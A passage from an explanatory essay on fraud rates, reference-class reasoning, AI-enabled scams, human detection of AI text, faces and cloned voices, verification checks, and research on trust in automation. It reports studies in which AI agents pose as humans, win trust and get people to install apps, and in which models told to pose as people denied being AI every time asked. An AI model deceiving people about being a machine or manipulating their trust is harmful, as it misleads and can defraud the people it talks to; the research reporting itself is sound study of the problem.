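Most of these frauds did not depend on the victim trusting anyone. More than 60% involved bank or credit accounts, for example when a thief used someone's card details. In a more detailed bulletin for the year to March 2025, the ONS reports that victim and offender had no contact in 79% of frauds. The rates in the table come from that bulletin and the population figure of 49 million.

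| What is counted | Frauds a year per 100 people |
|---|---|
| All frauds | 8.6 |
| Frauds with a financial loss | 6.1 |
| Frauds with a loss that nobody fully reimbursed | 1.8 |
| Frauds with a loss of £1,000 or more | 0.7 |
| Frauds in which victim and offender had any contact | 1.8 |
| Frauds that began with contact in person | 0.16 |

A fraud that begins face to face therefore happens about once a year for every 600 people. When victim and offender had contact, the contact began with a phone call in 39% of cases, online in 32%, and with a text message in only 4%. Texts are far more prominent in the American complaints, probably in part because people also report texts that didn't fool them.

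The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. It also finds few people with very large losses, since only about 1% of those who lost money lost £10,000 or more.

Estimates of the share of American adults who are victims of fraud differ by a factor of eight between two surveys. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* cites an FTC survey in which about one adult in ten was a victim each year. In 2017 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked 51,000 people about seven kinds of fraud, and 1.25% had been victims. Fraud is unlikely to have fallen by seven eighths in the few years between the surveys, so the gap must come mostly from differences in how the surveys defined fraud and asked about it.

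### How the reference class decides the answer

A yearly fraud rate isn't enough to judge whether a stranger on the phone is honest, because a few scammers can make a large share of such calls. One swindler, for example, approached 200 strangers a day.

Suppose one person in 1,000 is a scammer who contacts 1,000 strangers a week, and everyone else contacts one. Among 1,000 people, the scammer makes 1,000 contacts and the other 999 make 999 between them, so about half of all contacts from strangers are scams. Suppose scammers ask for money in 90% of their contacts and honest strangers in 1% of theirs.

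| Reference class | Scams or scammers | Honest cases | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger you pick at random | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| A stranger who approaches you | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| A stranger who approaches you and asks for money | 900 | 10 | 99% |

All three answers come from the same 1,000 people. A traveller who needs someone to watch her suitcase is much safer asking a passer-by than accepting an offer from a man who walks up to her. The odds that the person is honest are 999 to 1 if she asks, but only even if he offers. By Coleman's rule, odds of 999 to 1 are good enough to justify trust even if the contents of the suitcase are worth several hundred times the convenience of having it watched.

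The 0.1% is correct only if the stranger had no influence over her choice. Scammers can arrange for people to approach them. According to the FTC, many fake technical-support firms advertise online so that victims will call. In the Crime Survey, buying or selling something online was the most common reason for contact between victim and offender. A scammer may have steered someone into calling a number found in an advertisement, so following the FCC's advice to call the number on the bank card is safer than searching for the bank's number.

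In a YouGov survey of more than 36,000 American adults, 45% said they received impostor scams by text, email or phone every day, and another 24% said every week. If someone gets one such message a day and has a one in ten chance of becoming a victim in a year, at most about one message in 3,650 succeeds. The success rate was much higher in a survey described by the Better Business Bureau (BBB). Of 1,408 people who had reported a scam, 47% did not engage with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money. These people had all met a scam they thought worth reporting, which is a very different reference class from all the scam messages people delete.

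The yearly rate is low partly because people ignore nearly all of these messages. Someone who started answering them because the rate is low would face a much higher risk of fraud.

### Fraud by relatives, colleagues and friends

Complaints to the FBI are little help in comparing the risk from strangers with the risk from people the victim knows. The FBI classifies complaints by the kind of crime, and none of its categories shows whether the victim knew the offender. A mother whose son empties her account may also not want to report him. The Crime Survey could miss such cases too, because interviewers ask its questions about fraud. The ONS lets people answer the questions on domestic abuse privately because they under-report it to interviewers.

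In a telephone survey published in 2010, Ron Acierno and his colleagues asked 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over about financial abuse by relatives, and 5.2% reported that it was currently happening to them. That is nearly three times the Crime Survey's 1.8 frauds per 100 people in which victim and offender had contact. The two figures come from different countries and age groups, and financial abuse can include spending a relative's money without permission, which the Crime Survey might not count as fraud. Still, they make it doubtful that strangers are the main danger to older people's savings.

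This doesn't mean that relatives are less honest than strangers. Suppose a woman has ten close relatives and hears from 500 strangers a year, with a 5% chance that one of the relatives cheats her that year and a 2% chance that one of the strangers does. The risk is then one in 200 for each relative and one in 25,000 for each stranger. But she may give her relatives her bank card and delete most of the strangers' messages. A stranger with her bank card might be far more dangerous than any of her relatives.

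Access also matters at work. In its 2024 study, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of people defrauding their employers. The median loss was $145,000, and the longest-serving employees caused the largest losses. In the Crime Survey, by contrast, 70% of victims who lost money lost less than £250. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because employers are more likely to call in an examiner when a lot of money is missing, and they often have more money to steal than individuals do. The study also can't show what share of employees steal. It does show that long service, which employers reasonably take as a sign of honesty, also gives a dishonest employee more opportunity. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, much as people usually discover lies through a third person.

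Belonging to the same group can mislead people in a similar way. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, found many of his investors through Jewish charities and country clubs. Members took one another's confidence in him as evidence that he could be trusted, although few had checked anything. Such cases help explain how this kind of fraud works, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

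Many costly frauds begin with a stranger who takes time to get to know the victim. According to the FBI, the scammer in a typical cryptocurrency scam makes contact by text, social media or a dating app and persuades the victim to invest on a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, which look like a track record and encourage the victim to invest more.

### What the official figures show about AI

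In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints it labelled as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It can include scams that used no AI, such as a fake investment scheme that promised profits from an AI trading program. It also misses victims who never realised that software had written the messages or produced the voice. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

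Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, according to the FBI, which takes this as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment scams used no AI.

The average loss in complaints with the AI label is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference may arise because investment scams, which involve unusually large losses, make up 19% of complaints with the label but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average is $145,000 with the label and $118,500 overall, a much smaller gap in proportion. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI total, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses, so these figures show little sign that AI fraud affects older adults more than other fraud does.

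The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud actually cost $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. The estimate therefore has all the uncertainty of the FBI's AI label, and it also depends on the assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud report as often as other victims. BeSpacific describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the national total, but the FBI applies the AI label to complaints already counted under another type of crime.

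Even a perfect record of which scams used AI would not show how much fraud AI had caused. A scammer who writes his emails with a chatbot might otherwise have written them himself and stolen the same amount. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many people he would have reached, and how many he would have fooled, without the chatbot.

AI could also raise the base rate of scams among contacts from strangers, even if no one became less honest. The FBI warns that scammers can use it to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each appear different. If the scammer in the invented example used it to contact 10,000 strangers a week instead of 1,000, the base rate would rise from 50% to 91%, although still only one person in 1,000 would be a scammer.

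## Experiments on messages, faces and voices made by AI

A scammer who can hold ten times as many conversations does more damage only if the conversations are convincing. A convincing conversation used to take time, a command of the victim's language or an accomplice with the right voice. AI can now produce fluent prose, a pleasant face or a familiar voice for almost no money or effort. Such signs are reliable only while faking them is not worth it to an impostor, so researchers have tested whether people notice when AI has faked them.

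### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Judges chatted with both partners side by side for five minutes, knowing that exactly one was human. Some of the AI models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang.

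| System | Games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Judges who guessed would have picked the machine as the human 50% of the time. They called GPT-4.5 in character "human" 2.7 times as often as they did the real person, so that verdict was evidence that they were talking to the machine. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time, which suggests that some judges were careless or some of the people unconvincing, but judges could usually tell people from a weak machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the models also passed when conversations lasted 15 minutes.

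Judges mostly made small talk and paid attention to how their partners wrote. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the AI to be easier to detect in Finnish, because everyday Finnish differs so much from the written language. Their 36 judges compared a person's answers with those of ChatGPT 5.2. Of the final verdicts, 47% were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. When judges relied on language, most often on whether it was colloquial, the share of wrong judgments was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. They did somewhat better when they considered memories and feelings, or the known limits of AI models.

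Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that such experiments depart from Turing's instructions. When they followed those instructions more closely, only one participant mistook the machine for the person. They used GPT-4, a much older model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A strict test may be the better measure of intelligence, but a few minutes of small talk is closer to what people have to go on when a stranger messages them.

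### AI-written text

Readers of a finished text can't question its writer. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by AI, and about 59% of the judgements were correct. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts, and their ratings did not distinguish AI's writing from people's. Texts from small models that anyone can download were as hard to tell from people's writing as texts from GPT-4o. In six older experiments, 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy.

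Some readers do far better. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by Wang, Xing and colleagues, 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which also describes the six older experiments, cites evidence that people who write with AI every day recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested whether people could tell if advice about diabetes and back pain was written by AI, and found that neither living with the condition nor a short training helped.

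Daily users have probably learned how chatbots write by default. GPT-4.5's results fit this explanation, since judges usually caught it until it was given a character to play. Detection software is much more accurate but has a similar weakness. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best AI models now recognise AI text as well as specialised detectors do, and that two of them named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But when the research organisation Epoch AI tested three popular detectors, the detectors caught almost all plain AI text but missed up to one in five texts that imitated a particular author, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

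Even a perfect detector of AI-written messages would not show whether the sender is honest. Suppose AI writes 90% of scammers' messages and 50% of honest strangers' messages. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and if 5% of all messages are scams, learning that AI wrote one raises the chance that it is a scam to only about 9%. AI use becomes weaker evidence of a scam as it becomes more common among honest people.

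### Synthetic faces

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people detect AI fakes at about chance level. People did better in more recent work on faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people equal numbers of photographs and synthetic faces. Before any training, people judging single images were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Their accuracy was 75% to 82% with GPT-5's images and 88% to 89% with those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

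The newer fakes were easier to spot because they looked too perfect, which untrained people notice, whereas the older ones had small flaws in places like the hair and earrings. However, the researchers didn't pick out the most convincing images, while an impostor needs only one good picture and can discard the rest. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities can pass as real.

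Training helped most when it matched the generator. A short lesson on GPT-5's typical flaws raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, while a general lesson made no real difference. For Stable Diffusion, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%. Accuracy had not significantly declined five months later, but an impostor may be using a different generator by then. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at spotting synthetic ones.

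Synthetic faces probably make less difference than cloned voices to judging whether a stranger can be trusted. Swindlers could already steal a photograph of someone attractive, and a trustworthy-looking face was weak evidence of honesty even when it was real.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played clips to 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were the same person. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two real people with similar voices. The other group heard single clips, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

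*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that deciding whether a voice is artificial is a different task from deciding whose it is. A mother who gets a call in her daughter's voice will probably consider only whose voice it is, and a clone passes that test more easily than the other. Knowing the speaker may not help her much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which listeners correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

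*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones could sound as real as human voices, and that listeners rated some AI voices as more trustworthy. The researchers removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the human ones harder to recognise.

Hesitations are no longer a safe cue. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), people and AI voices read the same scam scripts, including every "um". The 22 listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, and were right only 37.5% of the time. Half the clips were AI, so guessing would have scored about 50%, but the study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, and had too few listeners for the exact figure to be reliable. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners also did worse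 than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. Yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without taking it as a sign of a fake.

### AI-run conversations that win trust

Failing to recognise a machine does harm only if people then do what it asks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two new acquaintances, not knowing that one was an AI agent. They came to trust the agent more than the person and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the person.

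That is roughly ten people against four, and the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a professional swindler's practice. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show how many would have answered a stranger in the first place. It shows that an AI agent can build enough trust in a week for some people to act on it, at least when little is at stake. Bhatti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an automated phone caller got sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

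When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Another explanation, based on Levine's truth-default theory, is that participants had noticed odd things, such as the agent forgetting a name, but had little reason to treat them as clues until someone raised the possibility of a machine. One participant did ask whether a partner was a machine, and believed the denial. In a separate test, three AI models instructed to pose as a person denied being AI all 300 times the researchers asked.

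The researchers also interviewed 34 people with inside knowledge of romance-scam operations. All reported using AI daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages, but none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation. By 2025, a long, convincing imitation had therefore become much cheaper, but it still cost money.

### Mental proof

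Some signs of good faith are convincing because they take thought. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for an observable action that establishes something about a person's mind. Its simplest example is an apology. A man who has let a friend down can say sorry in a second. If he writes her a page about what he did and how it hurt her, he shows that he understands what went wrong, because he could hardly have written it otherwise. He also shows that he values the friendship, because the page would take anyone about the same time to write, but only someone who expected to keep the friendship would think it worth an evening.

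A chatbot can write that page in seconds, so the friend then learns little about his understanding or effort. A sign can still keep some of its value when AI makes it easier to produce. In the earlier invented example, a sign cost an impostor 150 and being trusted was worth 100. If AI halves the cost to 75, he gains by copying the sign. The sign would still be reliable where being trusted was worth less than 75.

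People seem to discount apologies that took little effort. In a 2023 study by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, people found an apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive if its writer had relied heavily on AI. They did not mind if the writer had used AI only to correct spelling or grammar.

This could mean that people hold the use of AI against the sender, or only that they learn less from the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, separated the two explanations by including unpleasant messages. Across two studies with 399 people, participants imagined receiving a message, and some saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it. In the first study, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way, which is close to asking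 for a likelihood ratio. The label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and made blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth after thanks and apologies, but not after boasting and blame.

The results suggest that people learn less from a message with an AI label. But the situations were imaginary, and someone whose real friend sends an apology written by a chatbot may well be insulted.

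Outside experiments, messages seldom carry a label saying whether AI wrote them, so readers have to guess. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues studied Airbnb hosts' profiles and found what they called the Replicant Effect. According to Shulman and colleagues, readers distrusted hosts whose profiles they knew or suspected to be AI-written, but only when those profiles appeared alongside human-written ones. Signalling theory can explain this, because hosts who seem to have made no effort look worse beside those who did. Since most readers are poor at recognising AI text, some of the hosts they distrust will have written their own profiles.

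### Believing impostors and doubting honest people

The clearest evidence of growing suspicion comes from an online listening game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In the game, 1,768 people judged recordings that had an even chance of being fake. Accuracy on fakes was 71%, close to the 73% in a similar 2021 study, but accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%, so the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict fell from about 2.7 to 2.0.

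Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings. That is plausible, but the two studies used different players and at least some different real recordings, which may have been harder to judge. The steady accuracy on fakes also doesn't show an important change, which is that listeners caught only 61% of fakes from commercial services, the kind an impostor can most easily obtain.

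The table applies the 2026 results to 1,000 recordings.

| Share of fakes | Fakes believed | Real voices doubted | Chance that a verdict of "fake" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 144 | 180 | 66% |
| 10% | 29 | 323 | 18% |
| 1% | 3 | 355 | 2% |

Where fakes are rare, listeners this suspicious would wrongly disbelieve more than a hundred honest callers for every impostor they believed. The voice-detection software in the same study was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, and 1% of recordings were fake, only about 15% of the recordings it labelled fake would actually be fake.

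The two errors also have different consequences. A mother who believes a fake call for help may lose her savings, while hanging up on a real one may leave her daughter stranded. Being more suspicious of every call makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. A check that an impostor is unlikely to pass can reduce both.

### Checks that an impostor can't cheaply pass

Suppose the mother thinks it equally likely that the caller is her daughter or an impostor with a clone of her daughter's voice. If she is as accurate as Barrington and colleagues' listeners and judges the voice to be real, the chance that the caller is her daughter rises from 50% to 63%. Instead, she could hang up and call her daughter's usual number. Suppose this would confirm 80% of genuine calls, because phones are sometimes off, and wrongly confirm 1% of impostors' calls. A confirmation would then raise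 the chance from 50% to nearly 99%. The 80% and 1% are invented, but calling back works because the impostor has to control the daughter's phone, and a better imitation of her voice doesn't help him do that. It fails if he has taken over the daughter's number, or if the mother calls a number he gave her.

A shared secret works similarly. It is what computer scientists call a proof of knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give two conditions for such a proof. An honest person can always pass, and an impostor almost never can. The name of a childhood pet fails the second condition if it appears on social media. A password agreed years ago fails the first if the daughter has forgotten it. A secret also becomes less safe each time someone says it aloud, because anyone who overhears it can use it.

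Cryptography can avoid that problem. A device can prove that it holds a secret key by answering a fresh challenge, without revealing the key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing he can reuse. The proof shows only that the right device answered, and a thief may have that device or may have persuaded its owner to approve a request. Someone also has to link the key to the right person, and an impostor who registers his own key under another person's name will pass every later check.

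Meeting in person is slow, but an impostor then has to show up with the right face and risk arrest. A video call is no longer a good substitute, since the people interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said scammers routinely use face-swapping software in short calls meant to prove their identity.

All these checks establish identity, which is most useful when the person has a track record. If the bank customer calls the number on her card, she reaches an institution she already has reason to trust. A woman who met a man on a dating app last month has no old number for him and shares no secret with him from before they met. She can insist on meeting him in person, which would expose an AI agent or someone on another continent. But a meeting would be a poor reason to send him money, because Madoff defrauded investors who could meet him in person.

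## Experiments on trust in alarms, forecasts and decision aids

Unlike an impostor's cloned voice, most of the machines people rely on at work aren't being used to deceive them, so the main question about a fire alarm or an autopilot is how often it is right. For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists and engineers studied how well people judge this, and researchers who study trust in AI still use their terms.

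### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite mistakes: misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, for instance by no longer checking it, and disuse, which is relying on it too little, for instance by ignoring an alarm. Lee and See describe a real case of each in *Trust in automation*. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for at least 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

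Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust only partly explains these mistakes, since an operator who trusts a machine may still have no time to switch it on.

Trust can also match a machine's average reliability without matching its reliability in any particular situation. Suppose a car's camera recognises 95% of pedestrians by day and 55% at night. A driver who always assumes 75% trusts it too little by day and too much at night. Lee and See call this a lack of specificity. They also describe poor resolution, in which large differences between machines produce only small differences in trust.

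People need to know a machine's performance, process and purpose to calibrate their trust in it. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues say make a person trustworthy.

The Royal Majesty's crew had evidence that the ship's navigation system performed well, but they missed a change in how it determined the ship's position. It used satellites until an antenna cable came loose, then estimated the position from speed and heading. Its record with a satellite signal was poor evidence of how accurate it would be without one.

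### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, and one case in 1,000 is faulty. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are faulty, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are genuine.

The alarm is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19, but a fault was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely after the alarm. Silence is much more informative in practice, because only about one silent case in 19,000 has a fault.

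The table shows the share of alarms that are genuine for a detector that catches 95% of faults.

| Share of cases that are faulty | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide, as it is in detecting lies, because a detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for this one.

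Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often occur because designers ignore the base rate when deciding how sensitive to make an alarm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, false alarms also occur because designers want to miss as few dangerous events as possible and so set alarms to sound at the slightest irregularity.

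That can be the right choice. By the same reasoning as Coleman's rule, an operator should check every alarm from this detector if a missed fault would cost more than about 53 times as much as a check, as it easily could in a nuclear plant. But the operator would then make more than 50 useless checks for each useful one, and many people would stop checking.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows that in cars, too, even a sensitive system will give mostly false warnings because collisions are so rare. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite data from ordinary driving that confirm this.

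### How people respond to false alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed faults. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

Some students worked without help and some had a perfect alarm. Others had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The rest had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

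Students took an average of 0.8 seconds to report a failure without an alarm, 0.4 seconds with the perfect alarm, and 0.9 seconds with the alarm that missed failures. With the one that often gave false alarms, they took 1.9 seconds, more than twice as long as with no alarm.

The students had good reason to double-check an alarm that was genuine only 40 times in 72. But it never missed a real problem, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Even during these silences, they did worse with the joystick than the students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole machine as unreliable.

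Students whose alarm missed some failures calibrated their trust better. They watched the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed. When the alarm did sound, it was always genuine, and they responded as fast as students with a perfect alarm. However, each group had only about eight students, and failures occurred in half of all cases, a rate that real operators rarely see.

Song and Wolfe's experiments show how much difference false alarms can make. In the first, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos that all contained a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side it was on. Three beeps half a second before the hazard began made them respond about 0.4 seconds sooner. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 11 metres in that time.

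In the second experiment, 48 other drivers watched videos, only half of which contained a hazard. For one group, beeps came in 80% of the videos with a hazard and 20% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 4. For the other group, beeps were equally common in both kinds of video, so they gave no information. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them.

The drivers may have had little to gain from the warnings, because they had no other task and already located 93% of the hazards correctly. In some earlier simulator studies, people braked sooner with warnings, even when more than a fifth of them were false. Police records also link collision warnings to fewer crashes. Warnings that attentive drivers ignore may still help drivers who are looking at their phones.

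### Complacency and automation bias

When a machine rarely fails, people tend to stop checking it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed nearly all of these malfunctions.

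Later work generally agrees that people are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable machines. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

Some of this neglect is sensible. If one case in 1,000 is faulty and the machine misses one fault in 100, an operator would have to check about 100,000 cases to find one missed fault. She might do more good by attending to something else. Neglect becomes misuse when a missed fault would be serious enough to justify the checks, or when the machine has become less reliable and she hasn't noticed.

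A trusting nature also does not fully explain complacency. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of a machine's failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, much as Carter and Weber found them better at detecting lies.

Automation bias is a related mistake in which people accept a machine's advice and stop looking for other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges they knew were accurate, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. They followed the aid's recommendations about two thirds of the time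 when the gauges contradicted them.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports similar mistakes with software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. People missed far fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but raised more false alarms when it marked the wrong one. They missed 21% of cancers when the software presented its marks one way and 32% when it presented them another way. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias among doctors is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. This is worrying because a doctor who accepts that result has no marked area to examine.

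In 2016 Paul Robinette and his colleagues staged a fire for 26 volunteers, one at a time. Each volunteer first followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot took a wrong turn on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had not used before, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

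The volunteers may have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment and so seen no danger in following the robot. Those who believed it was real had little time to think and may have assumed that the robot was designed for emergencies. In Lee and See's terms, they would then have given more weight to its apparent purpose than to its performance a few minutes earlier.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

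People sometimes lose trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, and everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. In one experiment, most of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, but only about a quarter of those who had seen them did. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

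Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. The advice was the same for everyone, but people moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Other researchers, asked to predict the result, had expected people to prefer human advice.

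The two findings are largely compatible. Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model if they had not seen it make mistakes, and Logg's participants had seen none. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* explains that people often expect a machine to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that something is fundamentally wrong with it, whereas they are more willing to blame a person's error on circumstances. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls especially quickly when a machine fails at something people consider easy.

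A single error by a machine is weak evidence that the alternative is better. If the model gets 20 forecasts in 100 wrong and a participant gets 30 wrong, the participant will make ten more mistakes per 100 forecasts after rejecting the model for its first error.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model and themselves. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and when participants had experience in forecasting. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose between advice from another person and from an algorithm, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 73% when they could adjust the advice afterwards, although those adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

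The type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and their colleagues, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred a person by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and humans for therapy or job interviews.

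This explanation is sensible but partly circular, because someone who thinks AI is better at a task and that nothing personal is at stake has few reasons to prefer a person. It also doesn't show whether people are right about which tasks AI does better.

A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. For example, in one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person but agreed with it just as often, so a study would have found aversion only if it measured their speed. Qin, Lu and their colleagues also found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes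 than in their behaviour, so a survey can exaggerate how much people will rely on it.

### How closely people track a machine's accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier experiments in which people relied more on a system if researchers had told them it was accurate or if they had seen for themselves that it was.

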